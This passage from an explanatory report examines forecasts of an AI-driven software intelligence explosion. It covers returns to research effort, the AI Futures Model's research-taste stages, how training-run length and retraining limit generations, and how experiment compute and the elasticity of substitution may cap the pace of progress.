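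A stronger objection concerns r, the returns to research effort. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argue that r is probably near or below 1 when the estimate accounts for researchers' need for computing power and data. Even if r started above 1, they expect it would fall below 1 soon after AI took over the research, and software efficiency would improve less than tenfold before the acceleration ended. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that r is about 4, well above Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2.

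They think even Forethought's doubling of r is too small an adjustment for new abilities. An older algorithm may need enormous extra computing power to match a newer one, and sometimes it can't match it at all. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs.

But the forecasters derived the figure of 4 from their own guess that five years of human research separate the median researcher from the best, and from the fivefold speed-up they attach to that difference, so it is not independent evidence. It also counts doublings of the research speed-up, while most other estimates of r count doublings of software efficiency, so they don't measure quite the same thing.

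Other critics expect that a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold back progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander replies that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that algorithms already account for about half of the gains since 2020. The work of Gundlach's team weakens the second point, because the largest algorithmic gains the team found depended on having more computing power.

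The blogger titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, focused on the separate forecast of when coding would be automated. Lifland accepted several of their points, though he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of modelling. The coding forecast also wrongly assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, even as new ideas became harder to find. Lifland says the takeoff forecast avoids this mistake because its estimate of the human years needed to close each gap already accounts for how hard ideas are to find at that stage.

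### A model built around research taste

In December 2025 the team, by then called the AI Futures Project, replaced both forecasts with one model, the *AI Futures Model*, which divides the process into three stages.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. To predict when this AI will arrive, the model extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before AI usually fails at it. The model relates that length to effective compute rather than to the date, so a slowdown in chip supply delays the automated coder and faster research brings it forward.

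The second stage runs from the automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches the best human's. The length of this stage depends on how good the automated coder's taste is at first, how fast that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research. In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

Taste matters more than coding in the later stages because the company has limited compute for experiments. Better coding lets it use that compute more fully, but with diminishing gains. Lifland recalls that in the model, unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so an AI with five times better taste gets five times as much research from the same chips.

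Whether taste alone could cause an accelerating rise depends on two numbers. One is the amount of accumulated research needed for the next tenfold gain in software efficiency. The other is how much that gain raises the value of the research AI does each month, by improving its taste. Lifland writes them as powers of ten and calls the exponents beta and m. This beta is closer to 1/r than to the β in the Jones model. Each tenfold gain then takes

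10^(beta − m)

times as long as the one before. Suppose, for example, that beta is 1, so every tenfold gain in efficiency needs ten times as much accumulated research. If m is 1.2, the AI's research becomes about 16 times as valuable, and the next gain takes 63 percent as long. If m is 0.8, its research becomes only 6 times as valuable, and the next gain takes nearly 60 percent longer. The AI Futures Project calls the first case a taste-only singularity.

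The team estimates beta by fitting the model to what happened over roughly the past decade. For m, it combines researchers' opinions about how much the best of them differ from the median with data on how quickly AI passed through the human range at other skills. Nobody has measured research taste directly, so the team assumes that AI will improve at it much as it did at those other skills.

The new method gives a slower rise than the 2025 forecast. In that forecast, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, and with only taste improving, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the simulations, and only 17 percent are at least as aggressive as the 2025 forecast. The AI Futures Project attributes most of this change to a lower estimate of how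 fast AI's taste improves. Its typical case is now fairly close to what Erdil and Barnett argued, although it still gives the faster case a substantial chance.

Takeoff could still be fast even with slower doublings, because coding and the supply of chips also keep improving. The model gives a 38 percent chance that going from superhuman coder to superintelligence will take no longer than the 2025 median of about a year. It also makes extremely slow takeoffs less likely than before, since a company whose software progress stalls can wait for more chips.

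Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjust the model's results by judgement. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26 percent chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43 percent chance within three years. He raises these to 30 and 60 percent. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy, which he thinks could matter after a year or so. It also doesn't allow for a company moving its plentiful AI workers to research that needs few experiments. Kokotajlo starts with the model's output under his own settings and moves some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on when coding will be automated.

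### When automation arrives and how long the rise takes

In the original AI 2027 project, the *Timelines Forecast* estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive, and a separate takeoff forecast estimated how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. Comparing real events with the scenario's calendar up to late 2026 can show whether AI is on course to automate coding by March 2027, but not whether superintelligence would follow nine months later.

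With median settings for both models, the new model moved Lifland's date for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, partly by correcting the error about diminishing returns. Slower growth in chips and staff, the inclusion of experiment compute, and other changes to the settings each added roughly a year.

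A later arrival of automated coding may still be some evidence that the rise to superintelligence will be slower. In the model, if coding is automated soon, AI must have needed relatively little extra computing power and research to get there, and the remaining milestones are probably closer too. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 percent have doublings that shorten faster than in the 2025 forecast, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure this link is right. He suspects a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated vast numbers of chips by then.

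In the AXRP interview, recorded some months before it appeared, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with a one-in-five chance that it would take more than about ten. This median isn't directly comparable with the one-year median from 2025, because it starts from an earlier milestone. An automated coder only has to replace the company's human coders, while the 2025 median started from a superhuman coder, which has to outdo a workforce 30 times as large and 30 times as fast.

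Lifland's median date was 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AI that matches top experts at nearly every mental task, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Subtracting the median dates gives a longer interval because both stages, reaching the automated coder and going from there to the expert-level AI, have a small chance of taking very long. For example, if two independent stages each have a 60 percent chance of taking one year and a 40 percent chance of taking ten, the median for each is one year. But there is only a 36 percent chance of finishing both in two years, and the median for the total is 11 years.

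Kokotajlo's dates were earlier and closer together, with medians of 2029 for the automated coder and 2030 for general AI. Lifland said both sets of dates might soon become a little earlier, after strong results from new models in early 2026. He didn't suggest that those results had changed his view of the rise. To judge the rise, he most wants to know how quickly research taste improves as AI becomes more capable. He suggested testing how well models of different strengths predict experimental results. To his knowledge, nobody outside the companies had seriously tried this.

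## How training runs limit the time between AI generations

An AI company improves its main models in steps, not continuously as the growth models assume. Its researchers collect better methods for months before they start a training run, and the AI that helps them gets the full benefit of those methods only when the run has finished. A seed AI would skip this wait because it could edit one of its own files and restart.

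A new architecture usually needs new parameters, since a model's old ones fit only the old design. To find them, the training program takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it, adjusts all the parameters slightly and moves on to the next batch. Each adjustment starts from the result of the one before, so the adjustments must happen in sequence. More chips allow larger batches and faster adjustments, but the benefit shrinks as chips are added.

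Most of this time has traditionally gone into pretraining, when the model acquires its general abilities. Fine-tuning then changes the model's behaviour or sharpens particular skills. It takes much less time, although Eth and Davidson observed in 2025 that it was becoming longer and more important.

### How long training runs last

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data reported by the news site Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A single chip would have needed about 6,500 years. More recent figures for the length of training runs are similar. Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that runs can take three months or more.

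Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the length of frontier training runs had grown by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020. The estimate uses 38 language models that were each among the five largest when released. Epoch expected the trend to end around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029, because runs longer than about nine months would no longer make economic sense.

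The argument comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. A company that starts a very long run commits itself to the algorithms and chips it has on the first day. A rival can start later with better ones and still finish with a better model. Suppose that algorithms and chips together become g times as good each year, and that a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. The run should then last

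1 / ln g years

Epoch estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. Multiplying these rates gives a g of 4.05, which implies a run of 8.6 months, compared with 14 to 15 months in the 2022 estimate. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* disputes the model behind these estimates. It also points out that run length matters for safety, since researchers have more time to inspect a model during a long run.

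Nine months is the longest run worth doing, but a much shorter run loses only about a third of the effective compute. By the same formula, a three-month run that ends on the same day as the 8.6-month run gets about two-thirds as much, because it starts later, with better methods. If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about a month. A company would therefore have good reasons to shorten its runs during a software intelligence explosion.

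A training run is also only part of the time between generations. In March 2025, runs took about three months, but a company's main models came out one to two years apart. The industry as a whole moves faster. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led Epoch's index of AI capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no model since then has led for much longer than three months. Several companies train models at overlapping times, so new leaders can appear more often than any one company finishes a run.

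### When steps allow runaway growth

Equations like the Jones model can give infinitely good software at a finite date, but only if the AI benefits from each improvement immediately. Ord examines what happens when there is a delay, comparing the feedback loop to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. A continuous equation describes such short steps well enough, but the steps in AI development can last months.

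Ord numbers the passes round the loop. A_n is the AI's ability after n passes, T_n is the length of the nth pass, and f(A) is the gain from a pass that starts at ability A. Then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

and the nth pass ends at time T_1 + T_2 + ... + T_n.

Each pass adds a finite amount, however quickly f grows, so ability is still finite after any finite number of passes. It can become infinite at a finite date only if infinitely many passes fit in before then. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirements: the lengths of the passes must add up to a finite total, and ability must grow without limit as the passes continue. He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps.

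If each pass takes half as long as the one before, as in the old model of computers that design faster computers, infinitely many passes take a finite total time. If every pass takes at least three months, or even one second, the total grows without limit. It also grows without limit if the passes shrink towards zero too slowly. For example, if the first pass takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month, and so on, the total has no limit, even though a hundred passes take only about five months and a million take about 14.

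When each pass of self-improvement takes time, the size of the gains matters much less than one might expect. Ord imagines an AI whose ability is multiplied by 2^A on every pass, while the nth pass takes 1/n units of time. Its ability grows extraordinarily fast but never becomes infinite. A second AI gains only 1/n on its nth pass, which takes 1/n^1.01 units of time. Its ability becomes infinite at a finite date because its passes shorten slightly faster.

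This example also shows that the theorem is little help in predicting the speed of a takeoff. The AI with enormous gains would exceed any realistic threshold within a few passes, while the other would gain less than 15 units of ability in its first million passes. An AI doesn't need infinite ability to surpass human researchers, and Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

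Under the theorem, growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any particular date, because each step has a minimum length. A forecaster who saw an AI measure grow by 10, 20 and then 30 percent in successive months therefore couldn't conclude from the acceleration alone that such a date was coming. This common inference does work in models where the rate of improvement is proportional to a power of A, since any faster-than-exponential growth in those models eventually reaches infinity. Ord adds that nobody can prove which kind of growth is under way from measurements over a limited period, since the answer depends on what happens later.

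Some measures could become infinite without much happening. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake is infinite if it never makes one, which only means the system is fully reliable at those tasks.

### The phases Ord expects

Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a floor, because every kind of improvement needs some minimum amount of time. If each pass brings the same proportional gain, he expects an explosion to go through several phases:

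0. Human researchers do all the work, and ability grows exponentially.
1. AI takes over more of the research and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate rises.
2. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
3. Ability approaches a ceiling set by the available hardware, algorithms or data, and progress levels off.

In phase 2, progress no longer accelerates, but it could still be very fast. If software doubles on every pass, it can improve 16-fold in a year with a three-month floor and about 4,000-fold with a one-month floor. So the important question in predicting a takeoff is how low the floor is.

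The phases depend on each pass bringing the same proportional gain. If the gains grow from one pass to the next, progress can continue to accelerate after the generation time has stopped falling. Suppose a company completes a run every three months, and successive runs improve its software 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold. After a year the software is almost 33,000 times better. The doubling time has fallen from three months to 11 days, while the generation time is still three months.

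### Nine doublings with a three-month floor

In a calculation by Chan and colleagues, nine doublings of software quality take about 17 months. The first takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 24 percent less time than the one before. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first two still take 4.5 and 3.4 months, but the other seven take three months each, for a total of about 29 months.

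But a minimum length for training runs sets a minimum time for each doubling only if each run delivers one doubling. In the last three months or so of the original calculation, software doubles four times. One training run could include all four improvements if somebody had already found them.

Improvements are difficult to find with the old model. The original calculation assumes that the AI researchers benefit from every improvement immediately. Under the same equation, researchers who had to work with one model for three months at that stage would improve the software about 2.6-fold instead of 16-fold.

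The table shows how long nine doublings take under different assumptions. In the last column, the company starts a run every three months using all the methods it knows that day, and the new model takes over the research three months later.

| Pace of software progress at the start | No delay from training | At least three months per doubling | Three-month runs that can include several doublings |
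|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 17 months | 29 months | 40 months |
| Ten times today's pace | 1.7 months | 27 months | 13 months |

At today's pace, the last column gives the longest time because the early runs each contain only about half a doubling, and the researchers still have to wait for them. With a tenfold head start, each run contains roughly one to three doublings, so a three-month minimum adds much less delay than it would if each run contained only one. Even so, training lengthens the process from less than two months to more than a year.

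These figures use Chan and colleagues' value of λ, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistically high, so the differences between the columns are more informative than any single number. They are also based on the assumptions that runs never get shorter and that the AI researchers gain nothing between runs, though a company would try to change both.

### How much retraining would slow an explosion

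Tom Davidson estimated the delay from retraining in what he calls a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

Davidson's central estimate is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, a company also has to halve the length of its training runs. It can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computation, instead of a better model with the same computation. This raises the number of doublings from five to six, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

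Retraining has a greater effect if progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. If one doubling of software would double the pace of progress without retraining, retraining raises the number of doublings needed to two. The figures from Chan and colleagues imply about 2.6 doublings without retraining and therefore 3.6 with it, an increase of nearly 40 percent.

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model. In it, a company has just finished a 100-day run that produced the first AI able to do all AI research, and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The company then uses half the chips from that run to look for better algorithms and half to continue training the AI. As algorithms improve, each extra unit of computation adds more to the AI's ability. The AI still changes little in the first two months, because the added training is small compared with the 100 days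 it already had.

The table shows how long software takes to become infinitely good in the model. Davidson uses infinity only as a convenient end point and expects progress to hit some limit first.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | First doubling time, if the amount of AI labour stays fixed | Without retraining | With retraining after a 100-day run | With retraining after a 30-day run |
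|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

So the delay is roughly threefold if the original run took 100 days and twofold if it took 30, much more than the simpler argument's 20 percent. Davidson explains that the 20 percent figure is based on the assumption that companies gradually shorten their runs as AI speeds up research, so the runs are already short by the time software is improving ten times as fast. In the spreadsheet, runs still take over three months when full automation arrives. Retraining therefore matters most if automation comes suddenly.

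If automation comes gradually, companies have an incentive to prepare in this way. Epoch's formula gives a one-month run at a tenfold pace, which is close to the 30-day case. Davidson thinks an explosion lasting less than ten months would be much more plausible if runs had shortened to a month or less before full automation.

His spreadsheet probably underestimates the delay when a company has to start again from scratch. A company that changes its architecture may have to discard the old parameters and wait for a complete training run. In the spreadsheet, the AI keeps its earlier training and improves continuously, so the model has no fixed generation time and can therefore reach infinity without contradicting Ord's theorem. Ege Erdil made a version of the model that includes retraining from scratch.

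However, the spreadsheet leaves out everything a company can do to improve a model without continuing its main training. Davidson's no-retraining column, with times of 1.3 to 8 months, describes these improvements reasonably well, since they take effect almost immediately. How close the real delay is to each column depends on how much AI progress requires a new model. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant of the slow processes that could hold back an explosion, but they know of no direct evidence on how much training runs would slow it.

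### Shorter training runs

In Eth and Davidson's example, a company whose new algorithms make training 30 times as efficient could use a factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to make the model more capable.

If each training run takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, the total time stays limited however many runs there are. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months, all the runs together take 20 months if each is 10 percent shorter than the last, or eight months if each is 25 percent shorter. This satisfies the Zeno condition only as long as the company can keep shortening its runs.

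Shortening training runs could become difficult well before their length approaches zero. Cutting a 100-day run to less than a day takes seven halvings, and each uses up a doubling of training efficiency that would otherwise have produced a better model. At today's pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, seven doublings take more than two and a half years. The adjustments in a run still have to happen in sequence, and somebody has to test the new model before it takes over the research. Eth and Davidson also acknowledge that a company might not be able to shorten every run and still make enough progress to keep the explosion going.

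### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

A company can also use reinforcement learning to train an existing model further by trial and error, which can be much faster than developing a new base model. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and the much stronger o3 in December. Both relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

The method works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. AI research is a promising subject for it, because an AI can change a program, run it and measure whether the result is better. Progress could be slower in subjects like biology, where feedback may have to come from laboratory experiments. Ord suggests that performance may level off on tasks without a clear way to score the results. If so, a company could have an AI that is excellent at speeding up code but only moderately good at choosing what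 to investigate.

Reinforcement learning also gets slower as the tasks get longer. A model can attempt thousands of short programming problems in an hour. If the task is an experiment that takes a day, the model has to wait at least a day to learn from each set of attempts, however many it makes at once. An AI may need many such tasks to learn research taste, which is very important in the AI Futures Model.

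Shorter forms of fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools have also produced large gains. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement made after the main training often helped as much, in a particular field, as using more than five times as much training computation, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times as much. A company can't multiply all these gains together, because many apply to different tasks and some overlap.

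Some software progress could continue without new base models. Eth and Davidson quote an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after the main training are worth about a threefold increase in training computation each year, compared with 2.8-fold for better training algorithms. If both figures are right and the gains multiply, they are equivalent to doubling training computation about every four months, or every seven and a half months with the post-training improvements alone. A company that stopped pretraining new models would then lose about half of its software progress at first, and probably more later, as it ran out of ways to improve the old model.

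### Better tools around a fixed model

The fastest way for an AI to improve itself is to leave the model unchanged and rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it instructions, tools and a way to divide up work. It can use the new version seconds later. This is the closest thing in current AI to a program that edits its own code. But testing whether the new scaffold is better takes much longer than writing it, and may require hours of trial tasks.

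Ord expects the gains from this loop to run out quickly, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An AI could improve the scaffold it uses to redesign scaffolds, but he thinks this is very unlikely to lead to runaway improvement while the model stays the same. A model that can't recognise a promising experiment will probably still have trouble even with better notes and more helpers.

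Companies can also reduce the computing power needed to run a fixed model, for example by storing its parameters with less precision, and immediately use the savings to run more copies. The extra copies can look for further savings, which allows a feedback loop without any training. But this doesn't make any of the copies better at research, and a company can compress a model only so far before its performance suffers.

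A company would use all these methods at once. It could update scaffolds every day and fine-tune its current model while the next one trained, so research could speed up between base models. A new base model might then allow further gains from tools and fine-tuning. But if the quick improvements ran out a few weeks into a three-month training run, the company would have to wait for the run to finish, and large advances would still come about three months apart.

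Forecasters can't yet tell how long the wait between AI generations would be, because companies publish little about their self-improvement loops. Ord proposes that governments require companies to report how long each generation currently takes, with separate figures for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

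## How computing power for experiments limits the pace

Suppose an AI company gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips. They can read, argue and write code a thousand times as much, but the company can run only as many experiments as before. If its chips can test 100 ideas a week, 100 researchers could each test one a week, but 100,000 researchers could each test only one about every 19 years.

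An increase of this size is realistic. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips one of these companies already has could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

The company would ask its researchers to choose the best 100 ideas to test each week, so its gain would depend on how well they can recognise a good idea before testing it. If they can't do this at all, the extra ideas are useless. If one idea in twenty now works, choosing perfectly would make the experiments 20 times as productive, or more if the researchers could also pick the ideas with the largest effects. The researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early, and design smaller experiments that answer the same question.

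### How companies divide their computing power

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running models for users. The estimate is based on figures OpenAI showed investors that September, so it includes projections for the last quarter. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that only 9.6 percent of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. Final runs also made up a small share at two much smaller Chinese companies, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

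After its final training runs, OpenAI had about $4.5 billion left. If it had spent all of this on experiments that each cost a hundredth as much as the final runs combined, it could have run about 900 in the year. More researchers could raise that number only a little, by reducing the time chips sit idle while people debug code or restart failed jobs, which happens more often during research than during a final run. AI engineers could recover some of that time, but it would be a one-time gain.

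Anthropic also uses most of its computing power for training, research and internal work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. At least $5.93 billion (66 percent) went to those uses, and at most 27 percent went to serving paying customers.

Companies have published much less about how they divide the computing power they use for research. Anthropic published first figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that research done by AI used about 12 percent of its R&D computing power in one week of July.

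Forecasters expect experiments to take much more computing power than running the AI researchers that design them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company that has automated its research would use 35 percent of its computing power for experiments, 20 percent for synthetic data, and 5 to 10 percent for running the AI researchers.

### The elasticity of substitution

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a company that wants to get the same research done at the lowest cost will increase its computing power per researcher by σ percent. A high σ means that computing power and labour can easily replace each other. A σ of zero means that the company needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs cars and drivers.

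The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output, K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Take equal weights, and let K, L and F all start at 1. If labour then rises to 1,000 while compute stays at 1, output at a σ of 1 is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. At a σ of 0.5 it is

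F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) = 1.998

so a thousand times as many researchers don't quite double output. Even unlimited labour could only double it. Output has a ceiling of this kind whenever σ is below 1.

The last column of the table shows how long ten doublings of software efficiency would take at each level of output. At the recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, they take 45 months, and each entry is 45 months divided by the rise in output. These times leave out training runs and hold only if ideas get no harder to find.

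| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Time for ten doublings with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 23 months |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 | 10 months |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 4.3 months |
| 1 | 32 | None | 6 weeks |
| 2.58 | 330 | None | 4 days |

So with the same researchers and the same chips, a thousandfold improvement could take from four days to almost two years, depending on σ. The result also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, a thousand times the labour raises output only tenfold at a σ of 1, and 1.5-fold at a σ of 0.5.

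The formula also suggests how a company should divide its chips between AI researchers and experiments. Suppose its chips, if used for nothing else, could run AI researchers equal to 1,000 times its present workforce. With equal weights and a σ of 1, the company gets the most research by giving half of the chips to AI researchers. With a σ of 0.5, it should give them only about 3 percent, because even that small share supplies plenty of thinking. AI 2027's projection of 5 to 10 percent for running AI researchers is consistent with experiments being the tighter limit.

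Whether progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and the returns to research effort, r, must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 if compute's weight, γ, is one-half and 3 if it is two-thirds. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. A human team of constant size could then set off an explosion by itself, which is hard to believe.

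These conditions describe the long run, and a ceiling can be very high. At a σ of 0.91, for example, research could still become about a thousand times as productive before reaching the limit.

### Two estimates from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure σ at AI companies. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the amount of computing power for research. They looked at how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

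The first version of their model treats all research computing power alike. It gives a σ of 2.58, which means that when wages rose by 10 percent relative to computing prices, companies used about 28 percent more computing power per employee. If this estimate is right, AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

The second version counts only experiments close in scale to the company's largest training runs. Results from an experiment on GPT-2 may not apply to a model thousands of times as large, so useful experiments may need more computing power as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide research computing power by training computing power to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. They also allow for extrapolation. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is informative, the company can run a thousand times as many. This version gives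 a σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, a thousand times as many researchers would add nothing.

Both versions fit the same history. Computing became far cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought much more of it per employee, which looks like substituting computing for staff. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to staff. In the second version, companies kept paying for these experiments because their researchers couldn't do without them.

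The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D as on its final runs. An error in the ratio doesn't affect either estimate if the true ratio stayed constant. But assuming a constant ratio means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate comes entirely from changes in hiring, wages, prices and the size of training runs.

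That makes the second estimate the weaker of the two, but the first has problems as well. If raw computing power were the right input, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed σ, but it reversed the result. The first estimate also falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently. They describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result, but it is below the threshold of 1 and the main result is above it, although the margin of error includes values on both sides.

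If the stock of chips stopped growing, final training runs couldn't use much more computing power than before, so near-frontier experiments would stop needing more of it too. But better algorithms wouldn't let a company run more of these experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that an algorithm that makes experiments twice as efficient does the same for the final run, so the number of experiments per final run stays the same. A company could use the gain to shorten its final runs instead, which would shrink the experiments that resemble them, but it would give up some improvement in the model.

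### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson had answered the argument about computing power a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he labelled a rough research note. He was responding to a post in which Epoch AI argued that σ between labour and capital is about 0.7 in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, Epoch wrote, a software intelligence explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

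Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of σ for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the pace of AI progress at between 2 and 100 times today's. He gives several reasons not to apply these estimates to AI. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, but a software intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They measure the effect of having more workers, while AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. And most of them cover short periods. Over longer periods σ seems closer to 1, perhaps because firms find new ways to use whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, whereas reorganising a factory may take years.

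These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figures, but they don't establish a better one. Davidson estimates that σ is between 0.83 and 1. He considers how fast progress could become if a company had unlimited superintelligent researchers but only today's chips, and finds a limit below ten times the present pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. His range for σ is therefore derived from an informed opinion about the maximum pace, which he formed partly in conversations with AI researchers.

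Within that range, he argues, limited computing power would hardly matter early on. With ten times the labour, output rises 2.8-fold at a σ of 0.83 and 3.2-fold at a σ of 1. With 100,000 times the labour, it rises 20-fold at a σ of 0.83 and 316-fold at a σ of 1. But he counts a thousandfold increase in labour as part of the early stage, and at that point output is already three times higher at a σ of 1 than at 0.83. That difference is enough to turn six weeks into more than four months in the table above.

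Davidson also lists ways in which a company could get more research from the same chips.

When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This helps only if such experiments remain useful as the best models improve. Davidson argues that they do. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so there are enough chips for far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This argument has some force, but the world's supply may be the wrong measure. A few leading companies do much of the frontier research, and they could have maintained their own number of experiments by buying a larger share of the chips.

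The reply with the most evidence behind it is that developers can extrapolate from small models. They have found regular trends, known as scaling laws, that let them use the results of small models to predict how well a much larger one will perform. In a software intelligence explosion, they would need to predict which new ideas will still help at full scale, which is harder. For example, a single small test would have undervalued the transformer, because its advantage grew with computing power. A series of small tests might have revealed the trend, but not how far it would continue.

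There is also some evidence that AI could improve the choice of experiments. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted more accurately than human experts, in some situations, which research ideas would succeed. A company with more ideas than it can test needs this skill most. But such tests use ideas that people have already tried, and an AI might find it harder to judge an idea unlike any of them.

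**Other ways to improve AI.** Davidson argues that a shortage of chips stops progress only if it blocks every way to improve AI, including better scaffolds and training data that AI systems generate themselves. He's right that a company would shift its effort to whatever still worked. But generating data takes computing power, and the gains from scaffolds may run out quickly if the model itself doesn't improve.

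Davidson notes that an unlimited number of AIs could replace experiments entirely by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning. He doesn't offer this as a practical method. AIs run on chips too, and reasoning through the calculation would take far more computing power than running it directly.

He concludes that a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't block a software intelligence explosion early on but could well do so later. Taking this limit into account, he gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

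### What a test would have to measure

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still described the evidence on computing power as mixed and asked for more data. They want policymakers to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. These figures would replace the crudest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's study, and changes over time would show whether companies respond to cheap AI labour by using more of it or by moving chips to experiments.

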